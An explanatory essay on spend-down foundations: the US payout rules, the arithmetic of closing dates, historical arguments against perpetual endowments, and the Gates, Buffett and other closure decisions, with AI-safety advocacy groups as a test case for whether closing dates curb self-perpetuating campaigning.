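# Spend-Down Philanthropy as a Guard Against Self-Perpetuating Advocacy

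## What is a spend-down foundation, and how could a closing date restrain advocacy?

A spend-down foundation is a grant-making charity that gives away its capital as well as its investment income and closes when nothing is left. Most foundations in the United States instead invest their capital, spend a small part of it each year and expect to continue indefinitely. The choice has political effects because foundations fund a good deal of public advocacy. A group that lives on grants to fight a danger may come to depend on that danger for its funding. If indefinite funding lets the group keep campaigning after its case has weakened, a funder's closing date might stop it. Nonprofits that campaign for limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are a current test of this idea, since some of the limits they want also have no fixed end.

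### Foundations, endowments and the 5% rule

US tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. The IRS says a private foundation typically has one major source of money, usually gifts from a single family or company, and mostly makes grants instead of running programs. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, members of a family or a small group of individuals typically control a private foundation, and much of its support comes from investments. Public charities include churches, hospitals and universities, along with groups that actively raise money from many sources. An advocacy group that raises money from several foundations will normally count as a public charity.

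A foundation's endowment is the capital it invests to produce income. Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015), a private foundation must distribute a minimum amount each year, which starts from 5% of the market value of its assets. The calculation excludes assets the foundation uses directly for its charitable work, and it subtracts certain taxes and any debt incurred to buy the remaining assets. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains that the value is averaged over twelve months, so a brief drop in the stock market has little effect. A foundation that falls short has until the end of the following year to make up the difference. After that, it owes a 30% tax on whatever it still has not distributed, and a further 100% tax if it continues to withhold that amount.

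Under IRS guidance, grants, the reasonable administrative costs of charitable work, and purchases of assets for charitable use all count toward a foundation's minimum payout. A foundation that exceeds the minimum can credit the excess against later minimums for five years. If a foundation's payout rate (the share of its assets that it spends in a year) is 5%, grantees may receive less than that, because part of the spending may cover the foundation's own salaries and rent.

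Mintz and Hagle, two lawyers at the MacArthur Foundation, recount in *Perpetuity or Bust* that foundations had no minimum yearly payout before 1969, that Congress first set it at 6%, and that it cut the rate to 5% in 1976. The rate was a political compromise, but it was also meant to let a foundation with some low-risk investments pay the minimum and still keep the real value of its assets forever. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Now or Forever* (2016), the legal scholar Ray Madoff and the political scientist Rob Reich describe a debate in Congress in the 1960s over limiting the life of foundations to 40 years. Mintz and Hagle add that the Senate rejected a 25-year limit that Senator Gore had pushed for, and that Congress has not seriously considered a limit since. The law therefore requires minimum yearly spending but sets no closing date, so any closing date has to come from the donor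 or the board.

### Perpetual and limited-life foundations

A perpetual foundation spends little enough each year to keep its capital indefinitely. A limited-life foundation has committed to spending down its capital and closing, as the Gates Foundation plans to do in 2045. The commitment need not name a year. Definity (2024), a study of foundations' spending options, distinguishes a defined end date from a conditional one, which arrives when a stated condition is met.

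Few foundations have committed to closing, though perhaps more than before. *Trends 2025* (2024), the National Center for Family Philanthropy's survey of US family foundations, found that 13% of respondents had decided to limit their lifespan, up from 9% in 2015 and 2020. Another 28% had chosen perpetuity. Most had settled on neither, with 26% revisiting the question periodically and 32% having made no decision. In the same survey, 71% spent more than the 5% minimum, up from 55% in 2015. The trend is somewhat uncertain because the center changed its sampling between editions, and the latest respondents were richer than earlier ones.

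In *Limited Life Foundations*, Ostrower (2009) found no difference between limited-life and perpetual foundations on most questions about grantmaking. The study combined a 2003 survey of 850 foundations with employed staff, of which 8% planned a limited life, with later interviews at 29 foundations that had planned to close or had been undecided. Limited-life foundations were more likely to give general operating support often (46%, against 36% of perpetual ones), which recipients may spend on anything within their mission. Over a third of those interviewed about closing said that the plan had no influence on them. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Perpetuity or Spend Down*, a later summary of this research, notes that some of the foundations planning to close had set no date. A closing date that is vague or decades away may be little more than a statement of intent.

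### What a closing date does to yearly spending

The arithmetic of spending down is that of a mortgage seen from the lender's side. Suppose a foundation starts with a fund W, earns a real return r (the return after inflation) and wants to pay out the same sum P, in constant prices, at the end of each year for T years. After one year it holds W(1 + r) − P. That balance then earns the return again, the foundation makes its next payment, and so on. After T years the balance is

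W(1 + r)^T − P × [(1 + r)^T − 1] / r

Setting this to zero and solving for P gives the level yearly sum that exactly exhausts the fund:

P = rW / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

At a real return of 5% and a horizon of 20 years, (1.05)^−20 is about 0.377, so the foundation can pay out 0.05 / 0.623, or about 8.0% of the starting fund, every year. Over 10 years, it can pay out about 13.0% a year. As T grows, (1 + r)^−T shrinks toward zero and P falls toward rW, or 5% of the starting fund a year, which the foundation can pay out indefinitely. For a $100 million fund with no new gifts, the plans compare as follows.

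| Plan | Paid out each year | Total paid out by closing | When the perpetual fund's total overtakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close after 10 years | $13.0 million | $129.5 million | Year 26 |
| Close after 20 years | $8.0 million | $160.5 million | Year 33 |
| Never close | $5.0 million | No limit | n/a |

A closing date therefore raises a foundation's annual spending until it closes. Grantees of the 20-year foundation together receive about 60% more each year than they would from the otherwise identical perpetual foundation, but they receive nothing after it closes. The perpetual foundation eventually gives more in total, though it takes more than three decades to catch up. Actual practice is roughly consistent with this. *The Work of a Lifetime*, a guide from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, puts annual giving at 10% or more for some spend-down funds, compared with 4% to 5% for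 perpetual endowments.

Real foundations rarely spend this evenly. Ostrower's interviewees said that they had to move money into safer, lower-yielding investments as the end approached, which lowers r. With a real return of 3%, the level annual sum over 20 years drops from 8.0% to about 6.7%. Some boards also delay spending. One executive director told Ostrower that the foundation, although due to close, spent only a little above 5% while the board waited to see how its field developed. Such a foundation spends like a perpetual one for years and then has to spend a great deal quickly.

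For advocacy, the extra money a foundation spends before it closes matters as much as the end of its funding. Romanita Hairston, head of the perpetual M.J. Murdock Charitable Trust, suggested in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Should Every Foundation Sunset?* (2025) that spending down might suit a funder that wants to support advocacy on an issue while it has the public's attention. If the groups a foundation funds already favor too much restriction, a closing date will give them more money to push for it before the funding ends.

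### Three closing dates

"Time-limited funding" can refer to the date when the funder closes, when a grant runs out, or when the funded organization dissolves. Each can exist without the others. For example, a foundation might pay a group to campaign for a ban on a pesticide. If the foundation is perpetual and the group plans to carry on, but the money comes as a three-year grant, only the grant has a closing date, and the foundation can renew it as often as it likes. If the foundation will close in 2035 but gives the group a permanent endowment, only the funder has a closing date. If the group's charter requires it to dissolve in 2032, but a perpetual foundation promises to support it for as long as it exists, only the group has a closing date.

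Some of the limited-life foundations in Ostrower's study deliberately endowed grantees to sustain them after the foundation closed, though others disliked permanent endowments for charities as much as for foundations. An endowment given this way is an exit grant, a last and often large grant meant to help a grantee carry on alone, and it can move the money out of reach of the payout rule. Madoff and Reich point out that the 1969 law imposed a minimum payout on private foundations but left charities such as universities and community foundations free to decide how much of their endowments to spend. Capital that a closing foundation gives to an advocacy group could therefore last longer, under looser rules, than if the foundation had kept it.

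A funder's closing date is also a poor guide to the length of its grants. Ostrower found that limited-life and perpetual foundations were equally likely to make long-term grants. A group can therefore get years of secure funding from a foundation that is about to close, or only a series of short grants from a perpetual one.

### The argument, and the groups it concerns

AI safety organizations are nonprofits that work on the risks of advanced AI. Some study how to make AI systems reliable, some test systems for dangerous abilities, and some press governments for restrictions, meaning legal or agreed limits on developing or deploying AI. Not every organization wants sweeping restrictions, but some do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether states would accept a moratorium, cites an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit,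 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities in virtually every economically relevant field. The prohibition would hold until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *The Closing Window* (2026) says enforcement could involve thresholds on the computing power used to train AI systems, monitored data centers for all large clusters of AI chips, close tracking of chip production, and limits on research that would undermine the regime. People could still use existing systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) leaves the length of a pause for world leaders to weigh. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition, like some foundations, would end when a condition is met, and nobody can say in advance when that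 will be.

The case for using closing dates to restrain such groups rests on four premises:

1. Lasting money sustains lasting groups.
2. Lasting groups acquire a stake in the problem they work on. A stake here is whatever the organization or its staff would lose (income, role, standing) if a restriction were lifted.
3. That stake biases them toward restrictions without end.
4. A closing date removes the stake.

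If all four premises hold, a funder worried about self-interested advocacy has an easy remedy, since it can set a closing date without judging anyone's motives. This worry is familiar to donors, but usually about their own foundations. One woman told Ostrower that her family had limited its foundation's life mainly from a desire "not to create a self-perpetuating bureaucracy." The four premises extend her concern to grantees, but the extension is not automatic, because a foundation can decide when it will close but usually cannot decide when its grantees will.

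A grantee's survival also depends less on its funder's lifespan than the opening premise suggests, since a perpetual foundation can drop a grantee next year and a group that loses one funder can look for another. The claim that lasting groups acquire a stake in their own survival is a version of what sociologists call goal displacement, in which an organization's survival replaces its founding purpose. It is harder to establish whether that stake biases a group's advocacy, because a group that sincerely believes a danger is permanent may make exactly the same demand for a permanent restriction as one that wants to protect its payroll.

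The claim that a closing date removes the stake is most plausible when the organization itself is due to close. Staff who know that their employer will dissolve in 2032 cannot keep their jobs there by keeping a restriction alive, although they may still care about their reputations or hope for work at a regulator. If only the funder closes, the group loses one source of income but can seek others, perhaps by insisting that the danger is as great as ever. A grant's closing date could even have the opposite effect, since a group that must apply for renewal every two or three years has a regular reason to show that the problem still exists.

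## Why have critics said foundations should not last forever?

People objected to permanent charitable funds long before the modern foundation existed. In 1756 Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a young French official who later ran the royal finances, wrote the entry "Foundation" for Denis Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. It appeared in 1757, and *Encyclopedic Liberty* includes an English translation. Turgot defined founding as setting money aside to serve a chosen purpose in perpetuity, and he hoped to discourage anyone from doing it again. The philosopher John Stuart Mill took up the question in 1833, when the reform of Parliament had made the property of the Church of England and of town corporations a pressing issue. In "Corporation and Church Property," now in *Essays on Economics and Society*, he argued that Parliament could redirect old endowments without robbing anyone.

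Later critics wrote about charity more generally. Hobhouse's *The dead hand*, a book of addresses from 1880, covered English charitable foundations, including their effect on pauperism. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune building the retailer Sears, Roebuck, attacked perpetual trusts in The Atlantic Monthly in 1929 and 1930. He also arranged for his own foundation to close after his death, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, a pair of opposing essays by Heather Higgins and Michael Joyce.

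These critics make four arguments: that charitable purposes become obsolete, that the dead should not govern the living, that trustees drift from what the donor wanted, and that an institution with a guaranteed income comes to serve itself. The arguments often appear together, but they have different premises, so a reader who accepts one may have good reason to reject another.

### Purposes that become obsolete

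Turgot imagined a foundation that did real good at first, that its founder had guarded against neglect, and whose funds were safe from changes in the value of money. He thought even this foundation would go wrong, because its terms would stay fixed while society's needs changed. The crusades had given rise to countless foundations that had no use once the wars ended, and Europe was still full of leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared.

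This argument assumes that needs will change during the life of the fund, that the founder cannot foresee the change, and that redirecting the money will be difficult. Later cases support all three premises, at least for trusts with narrow terms. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, describes the will of Thomas Betton, an Englishman who died in 1723 and left half of a trust's yearly income "forever" to buy the freedom of British slaves in Turkey and Barbary. That trade ended in the 1830s. In St. Louis, Bryan Mullanphy left money for poor travelers on their way to settle the West. Higgins says that the trust had outlived its use by 1900, and that changing its purpose took seven court cases over more than 30 years.

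Rosenwald's favorite examples were of men his readers would have thought unusually wise. Benjamin Franklin left two funds, in Boston and Philadelphia, to make small loans to married apprentices. After 100 years, the money was to pay for specific public works. As Higgins retells it, the number of eligible apprentices dwindled and the funds never came near the size Franklin expected. By the time the money was available, the cities already had the works he had planned. In a passage Higgins quotes, Hobhouse had already drawn the general lesson that if the plans of the noblest people turn out to be unsuitable, nobody should expect better from an ordinary person writing a will.

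Courts can revise some of these trusts under a doctrine called cy-près, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible," which lets a judge change a charitable trust's terms while staying close to the donor's purpose. Traditionally, the terms first had to be illegal or impossible to carry out. Lechterman reports that about half of US states have loosened this rule, and that the Uniform Trust Code, a model law, lets courts act when the terms have become impractical or wasteful. But a court can act only when someone with an interest in the trust brings a case, so many obsolete trusts probably escape attention.

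A foundation with a broad mission may never need a court to change an outdated purpose. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* quotes the Rockefeller Foundation's purpose, which is "to promote the well-being" of humanity. Rockefeller's lawyer, Starr Murphy, defended that breadth by arguing that living people would always know more about current needs than a long-dead donor. Obsolescence is therefore a good reason to distrust a perpetual fund with a narrow purpose, such as redeeming slaves, but a weak reason to close a foundation whose trustees can spend its money on almost anything.

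### The dead and the living

Some critics would object to a dead donor's control even if the donor's purpose were still useful. The classic statement of this objection is Thomas Jefferson's 1789 letter to James Madison, which gave Lechterman's essay its title. Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living and that generations relate to each other as independent nations do. On this view, a permanent trust would resemble rule by a foreign country.

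Mill reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a founder's wishes deserve protection. He thought the founder's control should be absolute while protection lasts, since nobody would endow a professorship if ministers could take the money the next day. Protection should last for the founder's life and for as long afterwards as a prudent person can foresee, which he put at a moderate but unspecified number of years. Anything longer, he argued, makes the dead "judges of the exigencies of the living."

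Mill also thought English law was inconsistent. It had long limited a landowner's power to dictate who would inherit his land. Higgins explains that the common-law Rule against Perpetuities, which dates from the seventeenth century, generally limited private trusts to the lifetimes of people alive when the donor died plus 21 years, or roughly 80 to 100 years. Charitable trusts were exempt. Mill complained that the law therefore assumed a man could not know how his own descendants should share his property thirty years later, but could know how to educate children in five hundred years' time.

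The argument assumes that the dead have no rights or interests for the living to violate, that each generation should settle its own public affairs, and that permanent charities take that power away. Lechterman grants the first assumption but points out that the living benefit from the practice of honoring wills. Someone who fears large medical bills cannot safely give much to a local theater now, but can leave it whatever remains at death. He thinks the comparison with foreign rule fails because charitable trusts supply only part of the money for good causes and mostly have little to do with people's basic rights. A legislature can also override them. If a country nationalized health care, for example, the new system would supersede old trusts for medical treatment.

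Lechterman sees the remaining problem as one of bad judgment. He contrasts Betton's trust with a gift that Marie Robertson made to Princeton University in 1961 to educate students for government service. Princeton later used some of the money to prepare students for public-service careers outside government, and Robertson's family objected. Betton was wrong about the future, but Robertson may only have disagreed with her successors about how much work a state should hand to contractors, and she may have been right. Lechterman would let the law revise trusts that depend on plainly false beliefs and protect those that depend on merely controversial ones. He prefers periodic review of perpetual trusts to a fixed limit on how long they last, since some projects take decades to show results.

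That distinction helps least with advocacy. If experts disagree about whether a danger is serious, a foundation that pays for campaigns against it holds a controversial belief, and a reviewer applying Lechterman's test would have to leave the foundation alone. If the belief later proved false, the reviewer could act only after the argument was largely over.

Mill does not clearly support closing foundations either. He wanted Parliament to be able to change an endowment's purpose after a time, but only on strong grounds, and to stay as close to the original purpose as it usefully could. An editor's note to the essay quotes his *Autobiography*, in which he recalled that he had not condemned endowments in themselves. He wanted some provision for education that did not depend on what average parents would pay for.

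Defenders of endowments feared that interfering with them would discourage gifts. Hobhouse answered that the English Reformation began with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones, and The Spectator endorsed this argument when it reviewed his book in March 1880. So much else was changing at the time that this one episode cannot prove interference does not discourage gifts, though it does suggest that donors are not easily put off.

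### Donor intent

Modern conservatives usually fear that donors have too little control over their foundations after they die. Higgins argues that perpetual foundations eventually fund projects their founders would have hated. Her argument depends on the assumptions that a donor's wishes should bind a foundation, that successors depart from those wishes more as time passes, and that legal safeguards cannot prevent this. If all three are true, the donor's best protection is to have the money spent before strangers control it.

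Higgins gives several reasons why foundations drift from their donors' intentions. Donors often leave vague instructions, relatives give way to professional staff who never knew the founder, and almost nobody outside the foundation can hold its trustees to account. Even a clear purpose leaves room for opposite programs. Higgins imagines a donor who wanted to help poor children in the inner city and would have paid for condoms, followed by trustees who use the same money to promote abstinence. Those trustees could be sincere and still be within the foundation's stated mission.

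Mill therefore favored a time limit to protect the public from the donor, while Higgins favors one to protect the donor from later trustees. Mill was also angry at trustees who quietly diverted charities from their purposes, and he complained that the people who called reform robbery could watch this without the least discomfort. But he thought the diversion wronged the public that the charity existed to serve. He saw no reason to honor a donor's purpose once it no longer helped anyone.

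Joyce shares Higgins's view of the problem but rejects her solution. According to the introduction to their essays, he thinks donors and their allies can use law, culture and politics to keep foundations to their missions, and he prefers this to having the government impose rigid limits on private institutions. Another objection in the introduction is that any limit is arbitrary. If a foundation should last 20 years, why not 30 or 70? If the aim is strict loyalty to the donor, why not zero, which would require rich people to give everything away while they are alive? Higgins suggests different lifespans for different kinds of foundation, but legislators would then have to defend several numbers instead of one. Congress debated a 40-year limit in the 1960s but never adopted it.

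A donor who voluntarily chooses a closing date avoids most of these difficulties, because nobody else has to agree to it. The date reduces the risk of drift but does not remove it, and Higgins herself says that trustees may start to reinterpret a founder's wishes within ten years.

### The case for lasting longer

Rob Reich defends the long life of foundations with what he calls the discovery argument. As Boston Review summarizes it, foundations can run experiments that elected officials will not, because they do not have to win the next election or satisfy shareholders. Politicians tend to put off slow-moving problems, and some try to boost the economy just before elections. A foundation can fund a trial that takes decades to produce results.

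Reich has also made an argument about fairness between generations, with the political theorist Chiara Cordelli. According to Lechterman, they argue that just institutions need continuing investment in the social ties that support democracy, in preparation for rare catastrophes, and in innovation, and they doubt that governments alone will provide enough of any of these. Rare catastrophes are the hardest case for a funder that plans to close, because one may come a century later or never.

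The Boston Review essay, a reply to Reich, accepts a modest version of the discovery argument, in which foundations should outlast elections and business cycles, and perhaps their founders. But this supports a long life more clearly than an endless one, since a 40-year experiment needs a funder for only 40 years. The essay suggests that the argument may even favor spending down for donors who like to take risks. It also raises the concern that if foundations are better at patient work, they may indefinitely provide public goods that citizens ought to provide through their own government.

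Another defense of perpetuity relies on compound interest. Suppose a donor cares equally about people alive now and people born later, and an inflation-adjusted dollar will do as much good in the future as it does today. At a real return of 5%, $1 million grows to about $11.5 million in 50 years, so waiting appears to help far more people. One reply compares this promise to the "free energy machine" that the inventor Garabed Giragossian offered to the public in 1917.

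The comparison is a little unfair, since investment returns are real, but it is easy to show what the promise leaves out. Let h be the yearly chance that a fund becomes worthless for its purpose, whether because the need has gone, the trustees have changed course or a government has taken the money. If a donor invests W at a real return r and waits T years, the expected value is

W × [(1 + r)(1 − h)]^T

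Waiting beats giving now only if (1 + r)(1 − h) is greater than 1, which means h must be less than r / (1 + r). At a 5% return, h must be below about 4.8% a year. If h is 2%, the $1 million has an expected value of about $4.2 million after 50 years. That average combines a 36% chance of having $11.5 million to spend well with a 64% chance of achieving nothing.

The risks of obsolescence and drift reduce the gains from saving, but they cancel those gains only if they are quite high. The calculation is more sensitive to the assumption that a future dollar will do as much good as a dollar today. Franklin's plan failed partly because that assumption was wrong. His cities did not wait a century to build their public works. If a problem gets worse through neglect, the cost of solving it may also grow faster than the investments.

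### Guaranteed income

Turgot's account of how institutions decay is the argument closest to self-perpetuating advocacy. He began with habit, writing that a visitor who enters a hospital ward for the first time is overcome with pity, while the attendants walk about chatting and hardly notice the groans. Enthusiasm fades in any organization, so something else has to keep people working. The obvious candidate is the need to earn an income, which founders remove when they guarantee the staff one.

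Turgot argues that inspectors would not solve the problem, because they would be too lazy to report laziness and would want a share of anything stolen. Institutions also acquire defenders, since "there are always men who profit by them" and want to keep them going. He gives the example of a hospital that, when its income falls, cuts beds for the sick but continues to support its chaplains.

The argument assumes that zeal fades, that a secure income removes the pressure to perform, that the people who live on that income will protect it, and that supervision cannot correct them. Turgot supports these claims with vivid observations, but he does not count how many foundations had decayed and only asserts that almost all the old ones had. Higgins sees a modern form of the problem in perpetual foundations that put increasing their assets ahead of present needs. Ostrower found that limited-life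 foundations make grants much as perpetual ones do, which is a reason for caution. Reich's discovery argument starts from the same fact as Turgot's, that foundations do not have to earn an income. This freedom may make an institution lazy, or it may let the institution do valuable work that nobody would pay for today.

The endowments Turgot and Mill knew best belonged largely to churches, but their point about incentives applies more widely. Turgot wrote about hospitals and schools as well as convents, and Mill's definition of an endowment covered schools, almshouses and the estates of London's trade companies. The main difference from modern foundations is that Mill's clergymen could expect to keep their posts and incomes for life, while a foundation can dismiss its staff. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* stresses his economic complaint that endowments kept capital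 out of productive use. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) explains that older charitable endowments usually had religious ties and mostly consisted of rights to income from land. Turgot's economic complaint applies much less to modern foundations, since one that owns shares and bonds does not take farmland off the market.

Mill wanted Parliament to let existing clergy and university officeholders keep their full incomes for life, even if it ended their duties. This was partly a matter of fairness, since they had taken their posts on the understanding that the income was for life. He also thought it foolish to teach influential people that they could keep their families in comfort only by defeating reform.

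### From foundations to the groups they fund

Most of this case against perpetuity does not apply to a foundation's grantees. Obsolete trusts are a problem because their terms still bind people after the donor has died, but an advocacy group's board can usually revise its mission. The dead-hand argument barely applies to a group whose staff and donors are alive. Donor intent concerns who will control a donor's capital, and a living funder who dislikes a group's work can stop funding it.

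Only the argument about guaranteed income carries over to advocacy groups, because it concerns people who live on an institution's money, whoever provides it. Even this argument applies only by analogy. Turgot's officials grew idle because nothing they did could affect their pay. Most advocacy groups have to keep winning grant renewals, so they have less opportunity to be idle and more reason to keep finding work to do. But in both cases, the people inside have a stake in the institution's survival.

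Turgot's remedy may work less well for advocacy groups. He wanted to replace foundations with voluntary subscriptions, arguing that "If the need ceased, the liberality would cease." His example was Bayeux, a town in Normandy where the residents had formed an association to end begging by giving work to those who could do it and alms to those who could not. They could see in their own streets whether the need remained. Advocacy groups already depend on something like subscriptions, but donors to a campaign against a distant or technical danger may have to rely on the group itself to tell them whether the danger has passed.

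## Which large funders have set closing dates, and for what reasons?

On May 8, 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close on December 31, 2045. It is the largest foundation ever to choose to close, and its leaders have explained their reasons at unusual length. Several smaller funders have also set closing dates, and Warren Buffett has arranged for his children to empty a trust that may be even larger. These decisions are a good place to check whether donors use closing dates to stop charities from living off the problems they work on.

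### The Gates Foundation's announcement

In his letter announcing the decision, Gates wrote that there were "too many urgent problems to solve" for him to hold on to money that could help people. He planned to give away virtually all his wealth through the foundation over 20 years and expected it to spend more than $200 billion by 2045, about twice what it had given in its first 25 years. The $200 billion includes the existing endowment and his future gifts, and the final amount will depend on markets and inflation.

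Gates quoted Andrew Carnegie's 1889 line that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced." He also called Chuck Feeney a hero. Feeney's foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, had already spent all its money and closed.

By 2045, the Gates Foundation wants to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, free the next generation from deadly infectious diseases, and help hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. In *The road to 2045* (2026), chief executive Mark Suzman wrote that the foundation had chosen to close because it believed it could help solve these problems "for good." On that view, the foundation should close at about the time the problems are solved.

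The foundation may not meet its goals on that schedule. Suzman wrote that deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria had risen in the previous year, and that child deaths had almost certainly risen in 2025 for the first time this century. Gates wrote that the world would not eradicate polio without money from the United States, which was cutting its foreign aid. Even if it misses its goals, the foundation will close in 2045 unless its board changes the date.

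The closing date also doesn't cover all of Gates's giving. He separately funds work on clean energy and Alzheimer's disease, and he expects to support Alzheimer's research for as long as his help is needed.

### A date that has moved before

Gates wrote that the foundation's first charter, in 2000, had it closing "several decades after our deaths," meaning his and that of Melinda French Gates, then his wife. The rule later changed to 20 years after Gates's death, which is how the Gates Foundation (2025) described the old rule in its press release.

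In 2006 the Gates Foundation's chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, said that it would close 50 years after the death of the last of its three trustees, then the Gateses and Buffett. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Announces That It Doesn’t Plan to Operate Forever* (2006) reported that the change was part of the foundation's preparations for a $31 billion pledge from Buffett. In a statement quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Gates foundation won’t live forever* (2006), the foundation tied the closing date only to the Gateses' deaths and explained that the trustees wanted to spend everything "in this century" on a fairly narrow set of issues.

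By 2022 the Gates Foundation's governing documents allowed it to operate for only 20 years after the last of the three deaths, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates sees Gates Foundation winding down in 25 years*. Gates was already talking about closing it sooner, saying that he and French Gates would probably be around for about 25 more years to keep it on track. French Gates left the foundation in 2024.

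If Gates and French Gates both live to 90, the successive rules give the following closing years.

| Rule | Closing year |
|---|---|
| 50 years after the last trustee's death (2006) | 2104 |
| 20 years after the last death among Gates, French Gates and Buffett (2022) | 2074 |
| 20 years after Gates's death (as the foundation described its charter in 2025) | 2065 |
| Fixed date (2025) | 2045 |

Every change has made the closing date earlier. But the board made the latest change by amending the charter, so a later board might be able to amend it again. Gates will turn 90 in 2045 and may not be there to object. A grantee can reasonably plan around the date without treating it as certain.

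### Will $9 billion a year use up the money?

*Bill Gates pledges his remaining fortune to the Gates Foundation* (Beaty, 2025) reports that the foundation planned to keep its budget at around $9 billion a year. Over 20 years that comes to $180 billion, less than the $200 billion Gates promised. The gap looks larger once investment returns are included.

The NonProfit Times' *Gates Foundation To Sunset, Close in 20 Years* puts the foundation's net assets at $70.4 billion in its 2023 accounts, and Beaty valued Gates's remaining gift at $107 billion, for a total of about $177 billion. If the whole sum earned 5% a year after inflation, the first year's return would be about $8.9 billion, close to the planned budget of $9 billion. After 20 years of spending $9 billion a year in constant prices, about $173 billion would remain, or about $45 billion if the return were 2%.

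At a 5% return, the foundation would have to spend about $14 billion a year to use up all its money. Inside Philanthropy's *Think the Gates Foundation Is Too Influential?* similarly estimated in 2023 that the budget would have to grow by about half, and might have to at least double at its peak, for the foundation to close within the periods then under discussion. Without such an increase, the money could last forever.

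None of this shows that the foundation will miss its closing date. Gates said "more than" $200 billion, his fortune could shrink, and the board can raise the budget at any time. But if returns are good and the budget stays near $9 billion for long, the foundation will have a great deal to spend in its last years and could make very large exit grants. Some grantees might then be richer and more secure after the closure than before it.

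### Changes inside the foundation

On January 14, 2026, the foundation announced a record budget of $9 billion for the year, up from $8.74 billion. It also capped operating costs, such as salaries, offices and travel, at $1.25 billion, or about 14% of the budget. To stay under the cap, it will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 jobs by 2030, partly by leaving vacancies unfilled. Suzman says in *One year after Bill Gates surprised with the choice to close his foundation by 2045* (Beasley, 2026) that the foundation will review this maximum every year.

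Operating costs were then about 13% of the budget, and Suzman said they would have approached 18% by the end of the decade without a cap. On a $9 billion budget, 18% is about $1.6 billion, so the cap could free around $370 million a year for other spending.

This is the best evidence in the Gates case that a closing date can restrain an institution's tendency to grow. Suzman connected the two in a statement quoted in NonProfit PRO's *Gates Foundation Sets Historic $9B Budget Ahead of 2045 Wind-Down*, saying that the 2045 deadline required the foundation "to focus relentlessly" on the people it serves, and that as much of each dollar as possible should go toward results. In another statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), he spoke of careful stewardship of "finite resources." But the deadline may not be the only cause, since a perpetual foundation could also decide that its overheads were growing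 too fast, particularly when governments were cutting aid and its grantees needed more help.

Alongside the cuts, the foundation is creating a division for its African and Indian offices and will move much of its HIV and tuberculosis work from Seattle to Africa. It is increasing its budgets for vaccine development, polio, women's health, American education and AI. Gates has warned that people could misuse AI, but the foundation's AI spending supports uses in fields such as health and teaching, which is different from funding groups that campaign for restrictions.

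Suzman expected the deadline to make the foundation choose fewer and larger bets. He admitted to Beaty that this had left even its staff unsure which programs would continue. A closing date 20 years away can therefore threaten a grantee almost immediately if the foundation leaves the grantee's field out of its final priorities.

### Smaller funders and the Buffett trust

The Gates decision is exceptional in size, and most foundations have not followed it. In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's 2024 survey, 13% of foundations had decided to limit their lives. That figure counts large and small foundations equally, so the closure of one very large funder can matter more to grantees than a change of several points in the percentage. The survey also predates Gates's announcement, so it cannot show whether other donors followed his example. Elizabeth Dale, who runs a university center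 on philanthropy in Michigan, told Beasley that she works with a group of about 20 foundations that are spending down.

The Dorot Foundation, which had $158 million in assets, plans to close in 2034. It supports Jewish cultural and religious institutions along with social justice groups. Its president, Jeanie Ungerleider, says in eJewishPhilanthropy's *Dorot Foundation to spend down its endowment, sunset in 2034* that urgent challenges make this the time to use all the foundation's resources. Its executive director, Steven Jacobson, cites threats to democratic norms in Israel and the United States, and says he could imagine putting more money into protecting democratic systems.

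Closing could let Dorot do that on a much larger scale. At a real return of 5%, a foundation of its size could pay out about $24 million a year for eight years before running out of money, compared with about $8 million a year if it operated indefinitely. Dorot had not settled its plans when it announced the closure, so its actual spending may differ.

The Wallace Global Fund (2026) announced on September 16 that it would spend its endowment "down to zero." It presented the decision as a way to put all its money behind movements, and it challenged other foundations to pay out more "to meet this moment." This is close to the opposite of using a closing date to restrain advocacy, since the fund is spending down to give campaigners more money now.

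The Haas Fund, a family foundation in San Francisco, is due to close in 2028. Its grantees have about two years left to replace its money, while Gates Foundation grantees have almost two decades. Good Ventures, a major funder of AI safety organizations, also intends to spend down, but on a less definite schedule.

Buffett instead plans to leave nearly all his remaining wealth to a charitable trust run by his three children, who must give it away within about ten years of his death. Beaty cites a Forbes estimate that Buffett's fortune was $160 billion in May 2025. If the trust received that much and earned 5% a year after inflation, it would have to give away about $21 billion a year to spend everything evenly over ten years. That is more than twice the Gates Foundation's current budget. Few charities could absorb grants on that scale without growing very quickly, and the money would stop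 after a decade.

Buffett set a time limit so that people he knows would decide how to distribute his money. In a November 2024 letter to shareholders, he wrote that he trusted his children to do this but could not foresee the priorities or abilities of the generations after them. The time limit does not apply to the organizations that receive the grants.

### Spending more without closing

A foundation can respond to an emergency without closing. The MacArthur Foundation said in 2025 that it would raise its payout rate to at least 6% for 2025 and 2026. The Marguerite Casey Foundation, which supports community organizing, increased its 2025 grants by much more. Both were responding to how the Trump administration's policies were affecting nonprofits, and neither set a closing date.

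A temporary payout increase like MacArthur's costs a perpetual foundation little. If a fund earns 5% a year after inflation and pays out 6% of its value at the start of each year, it shrinks by 1% a year in real terms and still has about 98% of its capital after two years. Even if the foundation kept paying 6% indefinitely, it would take about 69 years to lose half its real value, and it would never reach zero, because each payment would be a percentage of a smaller fund.

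Urgency is therefore a weaker reason to close, at least when a funder expects the emergency to be short. The foundation could pay out 10% or 15% for a few years, then return to a lower rate and continue with a smaller endowment. It would need to close only if the best use of its money now was worth more than everything it could do later. Wallace and Dorot appear to have made that judgment, while MacArthur and Marguerite Casey can still help in the next emergency.

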